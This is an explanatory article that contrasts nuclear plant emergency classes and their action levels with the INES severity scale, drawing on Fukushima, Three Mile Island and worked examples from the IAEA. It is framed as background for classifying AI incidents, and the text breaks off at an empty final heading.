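# Nuclear emergency classes, the INES severity scale, and the classification of AI incidents

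## Two gradings that answer different questions

Nuclear power uses two separate gradings for things that go wrong. Plant staff declare one of a few graded emergency classes while an event is under way, and planners tie each class in advance to a set of actions. National authorities use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from Level 0 to Level 7, to tell the public how serious an event was, under guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). People often confuse the two gradings. The same two tasks, guiding the response and communicating severity, now arise for AI incidents (events in which an artificial intelligence system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm), and they are easy to confuse there too.

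The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant received both kinds of grade. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup diesel generators. TEPCO, the plant's operator, put the complete loss of alternating current at 3:41 pm and declared a "First Level Emergency" one minute later. A timeline from the American Nuclear Society (ANS) puts the power failure at 3:37 pm, so the gap may have been five minutes. TEPCO notified the economy minister, the prefectural governor and the mayors of the two host towns. A more serious event under the same law followed at 4:36 pm, and at 7:03 pm the government issued its *Declaration of Nuclear Emergency* (2011). Japanese law used its own steps, which served the same purpose as the international emergency classes.

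Nobody had confirmed a release of radioactive material at that point, and the government asked residents to stay where they were. By 16:55 UTC, shortly before 2 am in Japan, the authorities still reported no release but had ordered everyone within three kilometres to leave and told people within ten kilometres to stay indoors, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011).

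The INES rating reached Level 7, the top of the scale, only on 12 April, after Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had estimated how much radioactive material had escaped into the air. The rating was still provisional, meaning that authorities had issued it before settling the facts and might later revise it. The economy ministry (METI), to which NISA belonged, announced it in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating* (2011) and left the official level to a committee of specialists. Japan's Ministry of the Environment also describes the rating as provisional in its account of the accident.

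Officials declare an emergency to settle what people must do now, and assign an INES level to record how serious the event was. The evidence needed for a severity rating usually arrives too late to inform a decision about evacuation. At Fukushima, the people nearest the plant had been out of their homes for a month when officials rated the accident Level 7.

### Fuel, barriers and releases

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in its fuel. The fragments, called fission products, are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay, even after operators have stopped the chain reaction. A shut-down reactor is therefore safe only if its fuel is cooled for a long time afterwards, which normally requires electricity.

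Most plants hold the fission products behind three barriers. The IAEA's *Classification, Assessment and Prognosis During Nuclear Power Plant Emergencies* (2024) describes the innermost as the fuel and its cladding, the metal tube around the fuel pellets. The next barrier out is the reactor coolant system, a sealed circuit of vessel and pipes in which water carries the heat away. The third is the containment building, which encloses the other two.

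If cooling fails, the water around the fuel boils off. Once the water level drops below the top of the fuel, the exposed part overheats, the cladding bursts, and fission products that had collected between the pellets and the cladding escape. For emergency purposes, the IAEA takes a temperature of 700°C at the core exit of a large pressurised water reactor as the point where bursting starts. If nobody restores cooling, the pellets melt. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), written partly in response to Fukushima, advises that a failure to cool the fuel is likely to melt most of the fuel assemblies, even though no one can know the exact damage at the time.

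A release is the escape of radioactive material into the environment, and it requires a path through the barriers. The IAEA's working rule is that a release becomes possible once at least two barriers have failed. This means a core can melt while little radioactive material escapes, provided the containment holds. It also means control room staff can often foresee a release before anyone measures radiation at the site fence, which gives them time to warn the people outside.

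The size of a radioactive release is measured in becquerels, and one becquerel is one decay per second. This unit is very small, so INES uses terabecquerels (TBq), each a trillion decays per second. The number of decays is a poor guide to danger because substances differ in the dose they give people. Caesium-137 stays in the ground for decades, while iodine-131 loses half its activity every eight days. Raters therefore convert a mixed release into its iodine-131 equivalent, the amount of iodine-131 that would give the same effective dose.

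According to METI, NISA estimated in April 2011 that the release contained 130,000 TBq of iodine-131 and 6,100 TBq of caesium-137. The conversion counts each terabecquerel of caesium as roughly forty of iodine, so the caesium adds about 240,000 TBq and makes up most of the 370,000 TBq total.

Dose is the radiation that people receive, usually measured in millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert). It depends on the wind, where people live and whether they left in time, so a large release over an empty district may give small doses.

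### Where the two gradings came from

The emergency classes go back to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which part of a reactor core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges in its *Backgrounder on Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Power Plants* that the accident exposed weaknesses in how federal, state and local governments planned for reactor accidents and communicated during them. The NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued joint planning guidance in November 1980, according to a later draft revision, *NUREG-0654/FEMA-REP-1, Rev. 2* (2015).

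The four classes in the American scheme are, from lowest to highest, notification of unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Plants may use any of three guidance documents, but the classes are the same in each, according to an NRC training text. The NRC's *Emergency Classification* sorts events by their actual or potential consequences and by the resulting response on and off the site. *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, reports no general emergency in the United States since the criteria were introduced.

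The IAEA also has four classes, but they differ slightly: alert, facility emergency, site area emergency and general emergency. In a facility emergency, only people on the site need protection. A general emergency, the highest class in both schemes, warrants protective actions for the public before or shortly after any release. Protective actions reduce people's radiation dose, and include evacuation, sheltering and food restrictions.

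INES, by contrast, was created after accidents in the 1980s drew international media attention and governments wanted a common way to convey how much each one mattered, as earthquake scales do. In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened the experts who drew up the scale. They built on experience with similar scales in France and Japan, according to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009). The designers wanted each step to represent roughly a tenfold increase in severity, and they took care that lesser events would rate well below the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which is at Level 7. The scale at first covered only nuclear power plants, but it now also covers transport, industrial radiography and radioactive sources found in scrap metal.

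Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 on INES, although the scale was not created until eleven years after the accident. The late rating did no harm because its purpose was to compare the accident with others. An emergency class would have been useless that late because it is meant to guide the response while an accident is happening.

### The two side by side

The emergency class entries below follow the IAEA's 2024 guidance, and the INES entries follow the INES user's manual and the 2014 guidance. National practice varies for both.

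| | Emergency class | INES level |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Decision makers at the plant; the regulator may make its own assessment | Authorities of the country where the event happened, often on a proposal from the plant's operator |
| When | During the event, as soon as conditions call for it | Usually afterwards, once the facts allow; a provisional rating may come earlier, and a final one ideally within six months |
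| On what evidence | Current or expected plant conditions, such as instrument readings, failed equipment, a fire or an earthquake | The amount released, doses to people, damage to barriers, and weakened defence in depth |
| For whom | Response organisations on and off the site | The public, the media and technical specialists |
| What follows | Actions planned in advance, up to evacuation | Public communication, including internationally for Level 2 and above |
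| Whether the grade may change | Yes, as conditions at the plant change or staff expect them to | Yes while provisional; authorities should issue a final rating only when they are confident it will stand |

In the table, "defence in depth" means the layers of safety provisions meant to keep a fault from causing harm. INES counts damage to those layers even when nobody has been harmed. The plant conditions that decide an emergency class are called emergency action levels (EALs). They are observable and fixed in advance, and staff must declare a particular class when one is met.

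The gradings also differ in how useful they are in the first message about an emergency. The IAEA expects that this message, from the plant to officials outside, will probably contain little more than the plant's name and location, the emergency class, and the time of the declaration. That is enough because the officials already have a plan for each class, whereas an INES level would give them no instructions.

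The United States keeps the two gradings separate. The NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* says the agency does not require plants to use INES when classifying events or notifying anyone off the site. The NRC itself sends INES ratings to the IAEA for events at Level 2 or above and for others that attract international interest.

### What the IAEA says, and why people still confuse them

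The IAEA wrote in its user's manual that INES "should not be confused with emergency classification systems" and that the extent of the emergency response is no basis for a rating. On its current web page for the scale, *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, it warns that countries should not use INES "to trigger emergency response actions". In 2014 the IAEA explained this by saying that responders act before harm occurs, whereas INES "looks backwards at an event".

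The user's manual also presents INES as a means of communicating promptly, and the IAEA encourages countries to share significant events internationally within 24 hours if possible. This is reasonable, since rumours can spread when officials say nothing. But INES works best in hindsight, and prompt communication means issuing ratings in the middle of an emergency, when the public is listening for instructions. The IAEA's compromise is to use provisional ratings, which do not remove this difficulty.

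Levels on one grading do not convert to levels on the other, although it is natural to assume that the top levels correspond because both gradings are ordered. For example, a plant may declare a general emergency because a large release looks likely, and the release may then turn out small.

The vocabulary doesn't make the distinction clear either. On INES, Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", with names such as "serious incident" for Level 3 and "major accident" for Level 7. Emergency classes use "alert" and "emergency". An outsider can't tell from the words alone whether a "site area emergency" is worse than an "accident with local consequences", or that the two shouldn't be compared. Even the NRC calls INES an "event classification system", on a page it files under emergency preparedness.

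The two gradings are easy to confuse, mostly because the public hears both during the same crisis. In a single bulletin on 12 March 2011, the IAEA (2011) reported that some 30,000 people had left the area around the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant and that Japan had placed Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi at Level 4 on INES. In model answers the IAEA later drafted for press officers, a spokesperson who is asked why there is no INES rating yet may reply that the plant has declared a general emergency, that measures to protect the public are under way, and that a further report in a few hours may include a rating. The answer is accurate, but a listener who knows neither scheme could easily mistake the rating for the next stage of the alarm.

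When the Fukushima rating rose in April, the announcement heightened international concern that circumstances might worsen, according to Merrifield's *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (2011), a post on the American Nuclear Society's blog. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan also feared that many people would misunderstand the news. The society wrote in its *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* that conditions at the plant had not changed over those days and that radiation levels around it were gradually falling.

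## How an emergency class is declared within minutes

Plant staff can declare an emergency class quickly because they only have to recognise that one of the conditions listed in the emergency action levels (EALs) has arisen. They don't have to explain the condition or know how it will end.

### The classes, and the word "alert"

The four US classes for reactors describe the state of the plant and the release that staff expect. In the NRC's definitions, a notification of unusual event means a potential decline in the plant's safety, with no release expected to need off-site monitoring or response. An alert means a substantial decline, actual or potential, with any release expected to stay at a small fraction of the Environmental Protection Agency's protective action guides, the doses at which authorities consider steps to protect the public.

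In a site area emergency, major functions that protect the public have failed or probably will, but staff do not expect a release to exceed the guides except near the site boundary. In a general emergency, the core has suffered substantial damage or is about to, and the containment might also fail. A release could then exceed the guides well beyond the site.

People living nearby normally don't need to do anything in an emergency of the two lower classes. *Emergency Classification Levels* (2024), a public information sheet from the Arizona Emergency Information Network, describes both classes as a "minor problem". For more serious events, officials sound sirens if residents need to act, and then give them instructions.

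The IAEA defines its classes by the actions they call for. In an alert, staff assess the problem, try to limit it, and raise the readiness of the on-site response teams. In a facility emergency, they also protect everyone on the site. In a site area emergency, responders also prepare to protect people off the site and start taking measurements there. A general emergency calls for protective actions both on and off the site. The IAEA describes an alert as "an event" and uses "emergency" only for the three classes above it.

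The same class names rank at different levels in different schemes. The NRC has a separate pair of classes for sites that make nuclear fuel or handle nuclear materials.

| Position, from the lowest | US reactors | US fuel and materials sites | IAEA, for power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notification of unusual event | Alert | Alert |
| 2 | Alert | Site area emergency | Facility emergency |
| 3 | Site area emergency | (none) | Site area emergency |
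| 4 | General emergency | (none) | General emergency |

An alert is the mildest of the IAEA's classes, so an official used to them could assume the same of an alert at a US reactor, where the scheme has a milder class. A site area emergency is the highest class at a US fuel factory but the second highest at a US reactor. The rows show only the order within each scheme, and classes in the same row are not equally serious.

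### Emergency action levels

The IAEA sorts emergency action levels into four groups: radiation and dose levels, the barriers around the fuel, safety systems and equipment, and a mixed group of fires, natural disasters and attacks. Staff go through a flow chart of yes-or-no questions for each group that applies. If the flow charts lead to different classes, staff declare the highest one.

Most EALs are symptom-based, which means they depend on something instruments measure over a range, such as temperature or water level. For example, staff declare an alert if the water level is dropping in the spent fuel pool, where used fuel cools under water. If the water also reaches its boiling point, they declare a facility emergency. They move to a site area emergency if the boiling water is below its normal level and they cannot stop it falling, and to a general emergency once the fuel is no longer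 fully covered.

Event-based EALs are based on events that staff can identify, such as an earthquake, a fire or an armed attack. For an attack, the class depends on how far it reaches. Staff declare an alert for hostile action in the outermost security area, a facility emergency if it affects the protected area further in, and a site area emergency if attackers are inside the protected area. The innermost part of the plant, the vital area, holds equipment whose sabotage could have serious radiological consequences. An attack there is a general emergency even if nothing has broken.

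Because no list can cover every event, the IAEA's mixed group includes an EAL at each class for any other condition that the decision maker judges to warrant that class's actions.

Instrument readings can also be misleading. A high reading from a radiation monitor above a fuel pool may come from a fault or from contaminated equipment nearby, so the IAEA wants staff to have some other sign of water loss as well, such as a report from a worker. Several EALs for lost power or lost alarms apply only once the loss has lasted 15 minutes, which excludes momentary faults. The EALs specify these delays in advance so that nobody has to decide during an emergency how long to wait.

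US regulations require every plant to use a standard scheme of emergency classes and action levels. State and local plans must use the plant's information to set the minimum initial offsite response, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. The stated aim of the industry's scheme, NEI 99-01 (NEI, 2012), is that two plants using it should give similar events the same class. A county official can then plan for a "site area emergency" without studying the design of each reactor.

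### From an indication to a siren

The NRC sets the US time limits in *Appendix E to Part 50* of its reactor regulations. The details below come from CustomsMobile's copy, last checked for updates in late August 2026. Before a plant first uses its EALs, it must agree on them with state and local authorities and get the NRC's approval. The plant then reviews them with the state and local authorities every year.

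A declaration starts with an indication, such as an alarm, a gauge passing a mark, or a worker's report of a fire. Control room staff compare it with the EAL table, and the plant must be able to assess, classify and declare the emergency within 15 minutes. That period starts when indications that conditions have exceeded an EAL are available to operators, even if staff overlook an alarm. Once staff have identified the class, they must declare it promptly, even if most of the 15 minutes remains.

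Appendix E also forbids plants from treating the 15 minutes as a "grace period" for repairs. Without this rule, an operator who expected to restart a pump in ten minutes would have a reason to wait, to avoid declaring an emergency. If the repair then failed, people outside the plant would have lost ten minutes of warning. Staff may take urgent safety actions before making the declaration, but only if the delay still leaves state and local authorities time to protect the public.

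After declaring the emergency, the plant has up to 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. According to NEI, the company classifies the event and keeps supplying technical information, while state and local authorities decide what the public should do, including whether to evacuate. On site, each higher class brings in more of the emergency organisation.

The last limit applies to the warning system in the emergency planning zone, which reaches about 16 kilometres (10 miles) from a large plant. Its designers must aim to essentially complete the first alert within about 15 minutes. In the most urgent cases, the 15 minutes start when the authorities learn of the danger. If everyone used all the time allowed, residents would hear the warning about 45 minutes after the first indication reached the control room. In most events, the authorities would have longer to decide whether to sound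 it.

Plants may soon have another way to meet the emergency planning rules. The NRC's rule *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) created a performance-based option, which puts less weight on detailed requirements and more on showing that the emergency organisation can do its job. The rule excluded large light-water reactors, the ordinary type in US power plants. In a July 2026 press release, the NRC (2026) proposed opening the option to all reactor types.

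The NRC counts event classification among four planning standards that matter most for protecting the public, along with public notification, dose assessment and off-site protective actions. Under the proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a plant would still have to evaluate whether a change to how it classifies events made its emergency plan less effective. For changes to less important parts of the plan, it would only have to confirm that the plan still met the regulations.

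The timing of the final rule is uncertain. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December as the expected month, while the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 26 February 2027. The proposal was still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major reactor rule to become final under the same presidential order.

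### Why a general emergency comes before a release

In the IAEA's scheme, staff declare a general emergency once both the fuel cladding and the reactor coolant system have failed, even if the containment is intact. Fission products may still reach the environment later, through filtered vents or through the containment itself if the pressure inside rises too far. Losing the containment as well would make the release faster and larger.

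Officials declare an emergency class within minutes because evacuation takes time. After consulting experts from several countries, the IAEA settled on about ten hours as a reasonable time for authorities to carry out the first actions of an evacuation. If a release begins sooner than that, there is a significant risk that they will not finish. If officials waited for a monitor outside the plant to detect radioactive material, many residents would still be at home or on the road as it passed over them.

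Staff can also determine the class from radiation doses. They declare a general emergency if measured or projected off-site doses from a release exceed the national criterion for urgent protective actions, and a site area emergency if those doses reach a tenth of that criterion. The IAEA suggests a criterion of 100 millisieverts over the first seven days, or 50 millisieverts to the thyroid.

Specialists will want to know more, such as when the release will start, how long it will last and how large it will be. The IAEA wants them to work on these questions while authorities are already protecting people, and does not allow the analysis to delay that protection. The tools for calculating precise answers may not give accurate results in time, so early estimates often rely on expert judgement. Authorities can use later results to improve their earlier decisions, for example by evacuating a wider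 area.

The drawback of this rule is that the best protective action sometimes depends on the forecast. Evacuation can itself cause road accidents, severe stress and deaths among vulnerable people. The IAEA accepts that it might not be justified when a release will begin before people can get away and will last less than about eight hours. In that situation, it advises against evacuating hospitals and nursing homes. Authorities who act before they have a forecast may therefore move some people who would have been safer indoors. If they wait, everyone stays in place while specialists work on a forecast that may not be ready in time.

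### A plant loses all AC power

Suppose a storm cuts a pressurised water reactor off from the grid while it is running at full power. The thresholds below come from the IAEA's 2024 guidance. A US plant would use its own approved scheme, which might put the same conditions in a different class.

The reactor shuts down, and all but one of its emergency diesel generators fail to start, leaving the plant's safety systems with a single source of alternating current (AC). If this lasts 15 minutes, staff declare an alert. Later, the last generator stops too. This total loss of AC power, known as a station blackout, calls for an alert with no waiting period, so the emergency class remains an alert.

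At this stage staff may not know why the generators failed or when grid power will return. They can see that the electrical supply has failed, which is enough to declare the alert. Investigating the cause is one of the actions the alert triggers.

Batteries still supply direct current to the instruments and controls. If they fail as well, staff can no longer properly monitor the reactor, and after 15 minutes without direct current they declare a facility emergency. They also declare one if they lose major alarms or readings while there are other signs of trouble. The IAEA gives the example of a technician who has to leave the fuel building because the reading on his personal dosimeter is rising fast, while the control room has no radiation readings from there. Being unable to check the reactor is itself a reason to declare, so staff do not have to prove that it is in danger.

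Even with the batteries working, the situation gets worse. The fuel keeps heating the water, which stays liquid in this type of reactor only because it is under high pressure. Once the water is hotter than its boiling point at that pressure, it removes heat less well and the fuel may start to deteriorate, so staff declare a facility emergency. They cannot see the fuel or tell whether any cladding has burst, but they can use the water's temperature and pressure to tell whether it has passed this threshold. The IAEA does not apply the threshold to boiling water reactors, where the water boils during normal operation.

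Next, the coolant system starts to lose water. Rising pressure may force the relief valves open, or operators may open them under their procedures. The seals on the main coolant pumps may also start to leak, because the injected water they depend on has stopped flowing. A coolant system failure alone would be a facility emergency, but combined with a blackout it is a site area emergency, because water is leaving the reactor and the plant may have no means of replacing it.

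Staff can recognise the leak from falling pressure in the coolant system, rising pressure in the reactor building or water collecting in the building's sumps. They may not know the size or position of the break, which affect how soon the fuel will be exposed, but they can still declare the class because it requires only that the coolant system has lost its integrity.

The water level then drops towards the top of the fuel. Staff declare a general emergency when the cladding has failed or they expect it to fail. The class does not depend on how much of the core will melt, whether the containment will hold or how much radioactive material will escape, which nobody can yet say. It also does not depend on readings from monitors outside the plant, which may still be normal.

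It is important that staff can act on what they expect, because the last stage is fast. The IAEA gives rough figures for how damage grows with the time that the core is uncovered:

| Time uncovered | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| More than 15 minutes | The fission products that had collected between the pellets and the cladding escape from all the fuel |
| More than 30 minutes | 10–50% of the core melts |
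| More than 1 hour | The whole core melts, and may melt through the reactor vessel even if water returns |

If staff waited until the fuel was uncovered and then used all the time US rules allow, the warning would reach the public about 45 minutes later, when up to half the core could already have melted.

For the same reason, staff do not have to move up one class at a time. Almost every EAL in the IAEA's scheme applies to conditions that staff anticipate as well as those they observe. If staff can tell early in the blackout that no power will arrive before the fuel is exposed, they can declare a general emergency directly.

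### Raising, lowering and ending a class

An EAL sets a minimum class, so staff return to the table as conditions change and declare a higher class when any group of EALs indicates one. Specialists also try to predict the next change. In the IAEA's method, they estimate how long each piece of working equipment will last and work out which barrier would be at risk if it stopped. How long it lasts may depend on when a water tank runs dry or a battery runs down. If several failures could lead to serious damage, the specialists plan around the one that would do so soonest. The results go to off-site officials, who can prepare before the class rises.

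The regulator may ask the plant to explain its choice of class. The IAEA places this check after the declaration, so the plant does not need to wait for the regulator's agreement.

Staff need firmer evidence before they can rely on an improvement. In its forecasts, the IAEA does not count repaired or mobile equipment until someone has confirmed that it is connected and working, so a replacement generator still on its way to the plant is left out.

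For US plants, NEI 99-01 includes instructions for both raising and downgrading a class. The IAEA's guidance has detailed thresholds for entering each class but no matching set for ending an emergency. Appendix E requires each US plant to cover recovery in its emergency plan. Generally, staff can end an emergency when the plant is stable and no remaining condition warrants a class, but the exact terms depend on the plan.

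Some declarations turn out to be unnecessary. In the example, the grid might have come back ten minutes after the alert, before the reactor was in any danger. The alert would still have been correct, because conditions had met the EAL and nobody in the control room could know when power would return. Planners accept some unnecessary declarations because missing an emergency can do far more harm.

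Staff make a mistake if they declare an emergency because they misread a gauge and no EAL has been met, or if they hold back a declaration when conditions meet one. A US plant that delayed its declaration in the hope of restoring power would have broken the rule even if the power returned and nobody was hurt.

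## How an INES level is worked out

Rating an event on INES takes longer than declaring an emergency class. The rater has to establish what the event caused or nearly caused, and compare it with criteria in three areas. The criteria are in the user's manual, the IAEA's *INES* (2009), usually called the 2008 edition.

### The eight grades

Level 0, or "below scale", is for events with no safety significance, which the NRC's *INES Rating Information and User's Manual* lists as "deviations". It sits below the incidents (Levels 1 to 3) and the accidents (Levels 4 to 7). Events that have nothing to do with radiation or nuclear safety, such as the death of a nuclear plant worker from an electric shock, get no level.

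The table gives the main criteria. Releases are in TBq of iodine-131 equivalent, and the barrier criteria for Levels 4 and 5 are those for reactors.

| Level | Name | People and the environment | Radiological barriers and controls | Defence in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Release above about 50,000 TBq | – | – |
| 6 | Serious accident | Release of about 5,000 to 50,000 TBq | – | – |
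| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Release of about 500 to 5,000 TBq, or several deaths from radiation | More than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel melts | – |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Release of tens of TBq up to about 500, or one death from radiation | More than about 0.1% of the core's radioactive material escapes from the fuel | – |
| 3 | Serious incident | A radiation injury such as a burn, or a dose above ten times a worker's annual limit | More than 1 sievert an hour in a working area | One more failure would have caused an accident |
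| 2 | Incident | More than 10 millisieverts to a member of the public, or a worker above the annual limit | More than 50 millisieverts an hour in a working area | Serious weakening, with some protection left |
| 1 | Anomaly | A member of the public above the annual limit | – | Minor weakening |
| 0 | Below scale | No safety significance | No safety significance | No safety significance |

### The highest result wins

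Raters assess the event in every area that applies and use the highest level as its rating. Only the people and environment area goes up to Level 7. The barriers area applies only to major facilities, where a release could in principle reach Level 5 or more, so raters don't use it for a lost industrial source or a damaged package on a lorry.

One of the manual's examples concerns a radiotherapy machine that a clinic left behind when it moved. Two people took out the caesium-137 source, hoping to sell it for scrap, and broke it open. Friends and relatives came to see the material glow in the dark, and some took fragments home. Four people died. For a broken source, raters compare the amount dispersed with a danger threshold for that isotope. This source held about 2.5 times the threshold, too little for Level 4, which requires more than 250 times. The event is rated Level 5 because of the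 deaths. One death from radiation is Level 4, and more than three raise the rating by a level.

The number of people exposed also matters at lower doses. If nobody is injured, raters add one level when at least ten people exceed a dose criterion and two levels when at least 100 do. An event in which fifteen members of the public each receive 20 millisieverts is rated Level 3. If only one receives 20 millisieverts and the other fourteen receive between 1 and 10, the event is rated Level 2.

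### From a release to a level

The official definitions of the accident levels are vague on purpose. Level 7, for instance, requires a release equivalent to "more than several tens of thousands" of TBq of iodine-131. The IAEA thought precise figures would be out of place in the definitions because early estimates of a release are rough. To keep ratings consistent between countries, it suggests approximate boundaries in a footnote: 500 TBq between Levels 4 and 5, 5,000 between Levels 5 and 6, and 50,000 between Levels 6 and 7. It suggests no figure for the bottom of Level 4.

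To compare a mixed release with these boundaries, raters multiply the activity of each isotope by a conversion factor and add up the results. The factors for releases into the air include these:

| Isotope | Factor |
|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | 10,000 |
| Caesium-137 | 40 |
| Strontium-90 | 20 |
| Caesium-134 | 3 |
| Iodine-131 | 1 |
| Tritium (hydrogen-3) | 0.02 |
| Noble gases | effectively 0 |

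The IAEA acknowledges that the choice of iodine-131 as the reference was somewhat arbitrary, although iodine-131 is usually one of the more important isotopes in a release from a nuclear power plant.

One worked example in the manual is a fire in an air-cooled reactor that made plutonium. Operators were heating the reactor's graphite to release energy that had built up in it. Too much energy came out, and the fuel and graphite were soon burning. Air samplers 800 metres away measured about ten times the normal radioactivity. The fire took several hours to put out. Analysts estimated that 500 to 700 TBq of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 TBq of caesium-137 had escaped.

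- Low estimate: 500 + (20 × 40) = 1,300 TBq
- High estimate: 700 + (40 × 40) = 2,300 TBq

Both totals lie between 500 and 5,000 TBq, so the fire is at Level 5. About 95% of the measured activity was iodine, but the caesium contributes more than half of each total. If the raters had left out the caesium, the low estimate would have been exactly on the boundary with Level 4. The high estimate is nearly twice the low one, but this makes no difference here because the boundaries are a factor of ten apart.

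The same arithmetic gives the ratings in three other examples from the manual:

| Event | Release | Iodine-131 equivalent | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel overheats at a power plant | 2 TBq of iodine-131, 1 TBq of caesium-137, 17 TBq of noble gases | 42 TBq | 4 |
| A tank of radioactive waste explodes | 1,000 TBq of strontium-90, 13 TBq of caesium-137 | about 20,500 TBq | 6 |
| A reactor explodes and burns | 1.8 million TBq of iodine-131, 85,000 TBq of caesium, 10,000 TBq of strontium-90, and other isotopes | at least 5.4 million TBq | 7 |

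In the last case the raters didn't convert the other isotopes, because these three had already brought the total far above 50,000 TBq.

The factors apply only to releases into the air from nuclear facilities. If radioactive water leaks into a river, the dose depends heavily on the site, so the IAEA gives no general conversion and raters start from the doses people receive.

### Why release size and not dose

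Rating every accident by the doses people received would make a severe accident look minor if a good evacuation kept those doses low. It would also leave out any land the release contaminated.

The overheated fuel accident in the table shows the difference between rating by dose and rating by release. Police evacuated everyone within two kilometres of the plant, and nobody received more than 1 millisievert. The accident would be at Level 0 by dose, but it is at Level 4 by release, and the damage to the fuel independently gives the same level.

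Raters also ignore any evacuation, because emergency plans differ between countries and authorities sometimes take precautions that the release turns out not to justify. If an evacuation could raise the rating, a cautious government would get a higher rating than a complacent one for the same accident.

A high level is a poor guide to how many people were harmed. In 2014 the IAEA drafted an answer for press officers to give if asked whether Level 7 means a high chance of deaths from cancer. The answer is no, because the top two levels reflect only the amount of radioactive material released.

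### A core that melts inside its containment

The barriers area exists mainly for accidents in which the fuel is badly damaged but little radioactive material escapes. In the manual's example, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. The operators didn't know the valve was open, and they turned off the emergency water pumps because they believed there was still enough water. More than 10% of the fuel melted. The containment held, and the highest possible dose off the site was 0.8 millisieverts.

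The accident is rated Level 5 under the barriers area because fuel melted. The release was far too small for Level 4, and the doses were too low for any level. Without the barriers area, the accident would be rated Level 3, the same as a near miss in which no fuel melted.

Damage that does not meet the barrier criteria is rated Level 0 in this area. At another reactor, inspectors found that about 200 of 3,400 fuel rods had failed. About 0.06% of the core's radioactive material had reached the coolant, below the 0.1% needed for Level 4, so the event was rated Level 0 for barriers. It could still get a higher level for defence in depth.

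Nobody can measure fuel damage directly while the reactor is closed, so the IAEA recommends that operators and regulators agree in advance on signs of damage, such as the radioactivity of the coolant or the radiation level in the containment. These signs resemble emergency action levels, but they are meant to speed up the rating.

### Rating an event with no release

Most events that INES covers are failures of equipment or procedure that harm nobody. Raters use the defence-in-depth criterion to rank these events by how close each came to an accident. If they looked only at consequences, they would put all of these events at Level 0, whether a pump had broken or a plant had lost every means of cooling its fuel.

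For a running reactor, raters first ask whether there was an initiator, the manual's term for an event that the safety systems had to deal with, such as a loss of grid power. They then look up the initiator's expected frequency in the plant's safety analysis and work out how much of the protection against it was available. The table gives the basic ratings for initiators expected at least once in a plant's lifetime.

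| Protection available | The initiator happened | It did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | 0 |
| The minimum that the operating rules allow | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Less than the minimum, but enough | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Not enough | 3, or higher if the consequences warrant it | 3 |

When a rarer initiator occurs, the event is at Level 1 or 2 even if every safety system works, because preventing such initiators is itself a layer of defence. A gap in the protection against a rarer initiator that didn't occur counts for less than a gap in the protection against a common one, because an accident was less likely.

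Suppose a reactor has four backup diesel generators. If the grid fails and all four start, the event is rated Level 0. It is also rated Level 0 if one generator fails a routine test while the grid and the other three are available. But suppose staff discover that none of the four could have started during the past month, while the reactor was running. Even if the grid stayed up throughout and nothing leaked, the IAEA would expect a rating of Level 3, provided the plant had no other protection, because an ordinary power cut could have led to an accident.

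Raters can add one level if the event reveals a deeper problem, such as a fault that could disable several systems at once, inadequate instructions or a poor safety culture. In one example, an error during a test cut a plant off from the grid and sent a voltage surge through its electrical system. The surge knocked out two of four backup power units, which kept two of the four diesel generators from connecting. The control room lost many of its readings. Staff restored power by hand after about 20 minutes, and the reactor had enough cooling throughout.

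The plant's rules allowed it to run for a limited time with two of the four systems out, so the basic rating was Level 1 or 2. The raters chose Level 1 because all the cooling equipment was usable once somebody had switched the supplies over. They then added a level, making the final rating Level 2, because the same surge could easily have knocked out all four backup units.

Weakened defence in depth alone can never raise an event above Level 3, because Levels 4 and above are for actual consequences and a weakened defence only makes consequences more likely. An additional problem cannot push the rating past Level 3 either. If the month without diesel generators had ended in a power cut and a melted core, the melted fuel would have raised the event above Level 3.

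The limit is lower for activities whose worst possible outcome is less severe. If that outcome is a Level 4 accident, an event can rate at most Level 2 under defence in depth. If it is at Level 2, the limit is Level 1.

### Who assigns the level

The country where an event happens is responsible for rating it. Participation in INES is voluntary, and each participating country names at least one INES national officer, an expert who represents its authorities. According to the IAEA, national officers usually oversee the rating process, including how disagreements are resolved, and carry out at least the final review. They also post events on the IAEA's website. An IAEA advisory committee reviews past ratings for inconsistencies but does not issue its own rating when an event occurs. The IAEA asks other countries not to second-guess the rating, since they lack detailed information about the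 plant and the release.

Each country decides who rates its events. The plant's operator usually knows most about the event, but the public may not trust it to judge its own accident. Where INES is widely used, good practice is for operator staff who don't run the plant to propose a level and for the regulator to agree to it. Even so, the IAEA warns that operators may feel pressure to rate too low and regulators to rate too high, and that a company that uses INES levels to measure performance has more reason to argue for a low rating.

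If an earthquake or flood damages several reactors on one site, raters add up the releases and give the site a single rating for people and the environment. They assess damaged barriers and weakened defences separately for each reactor.

### Provisional and final ratings

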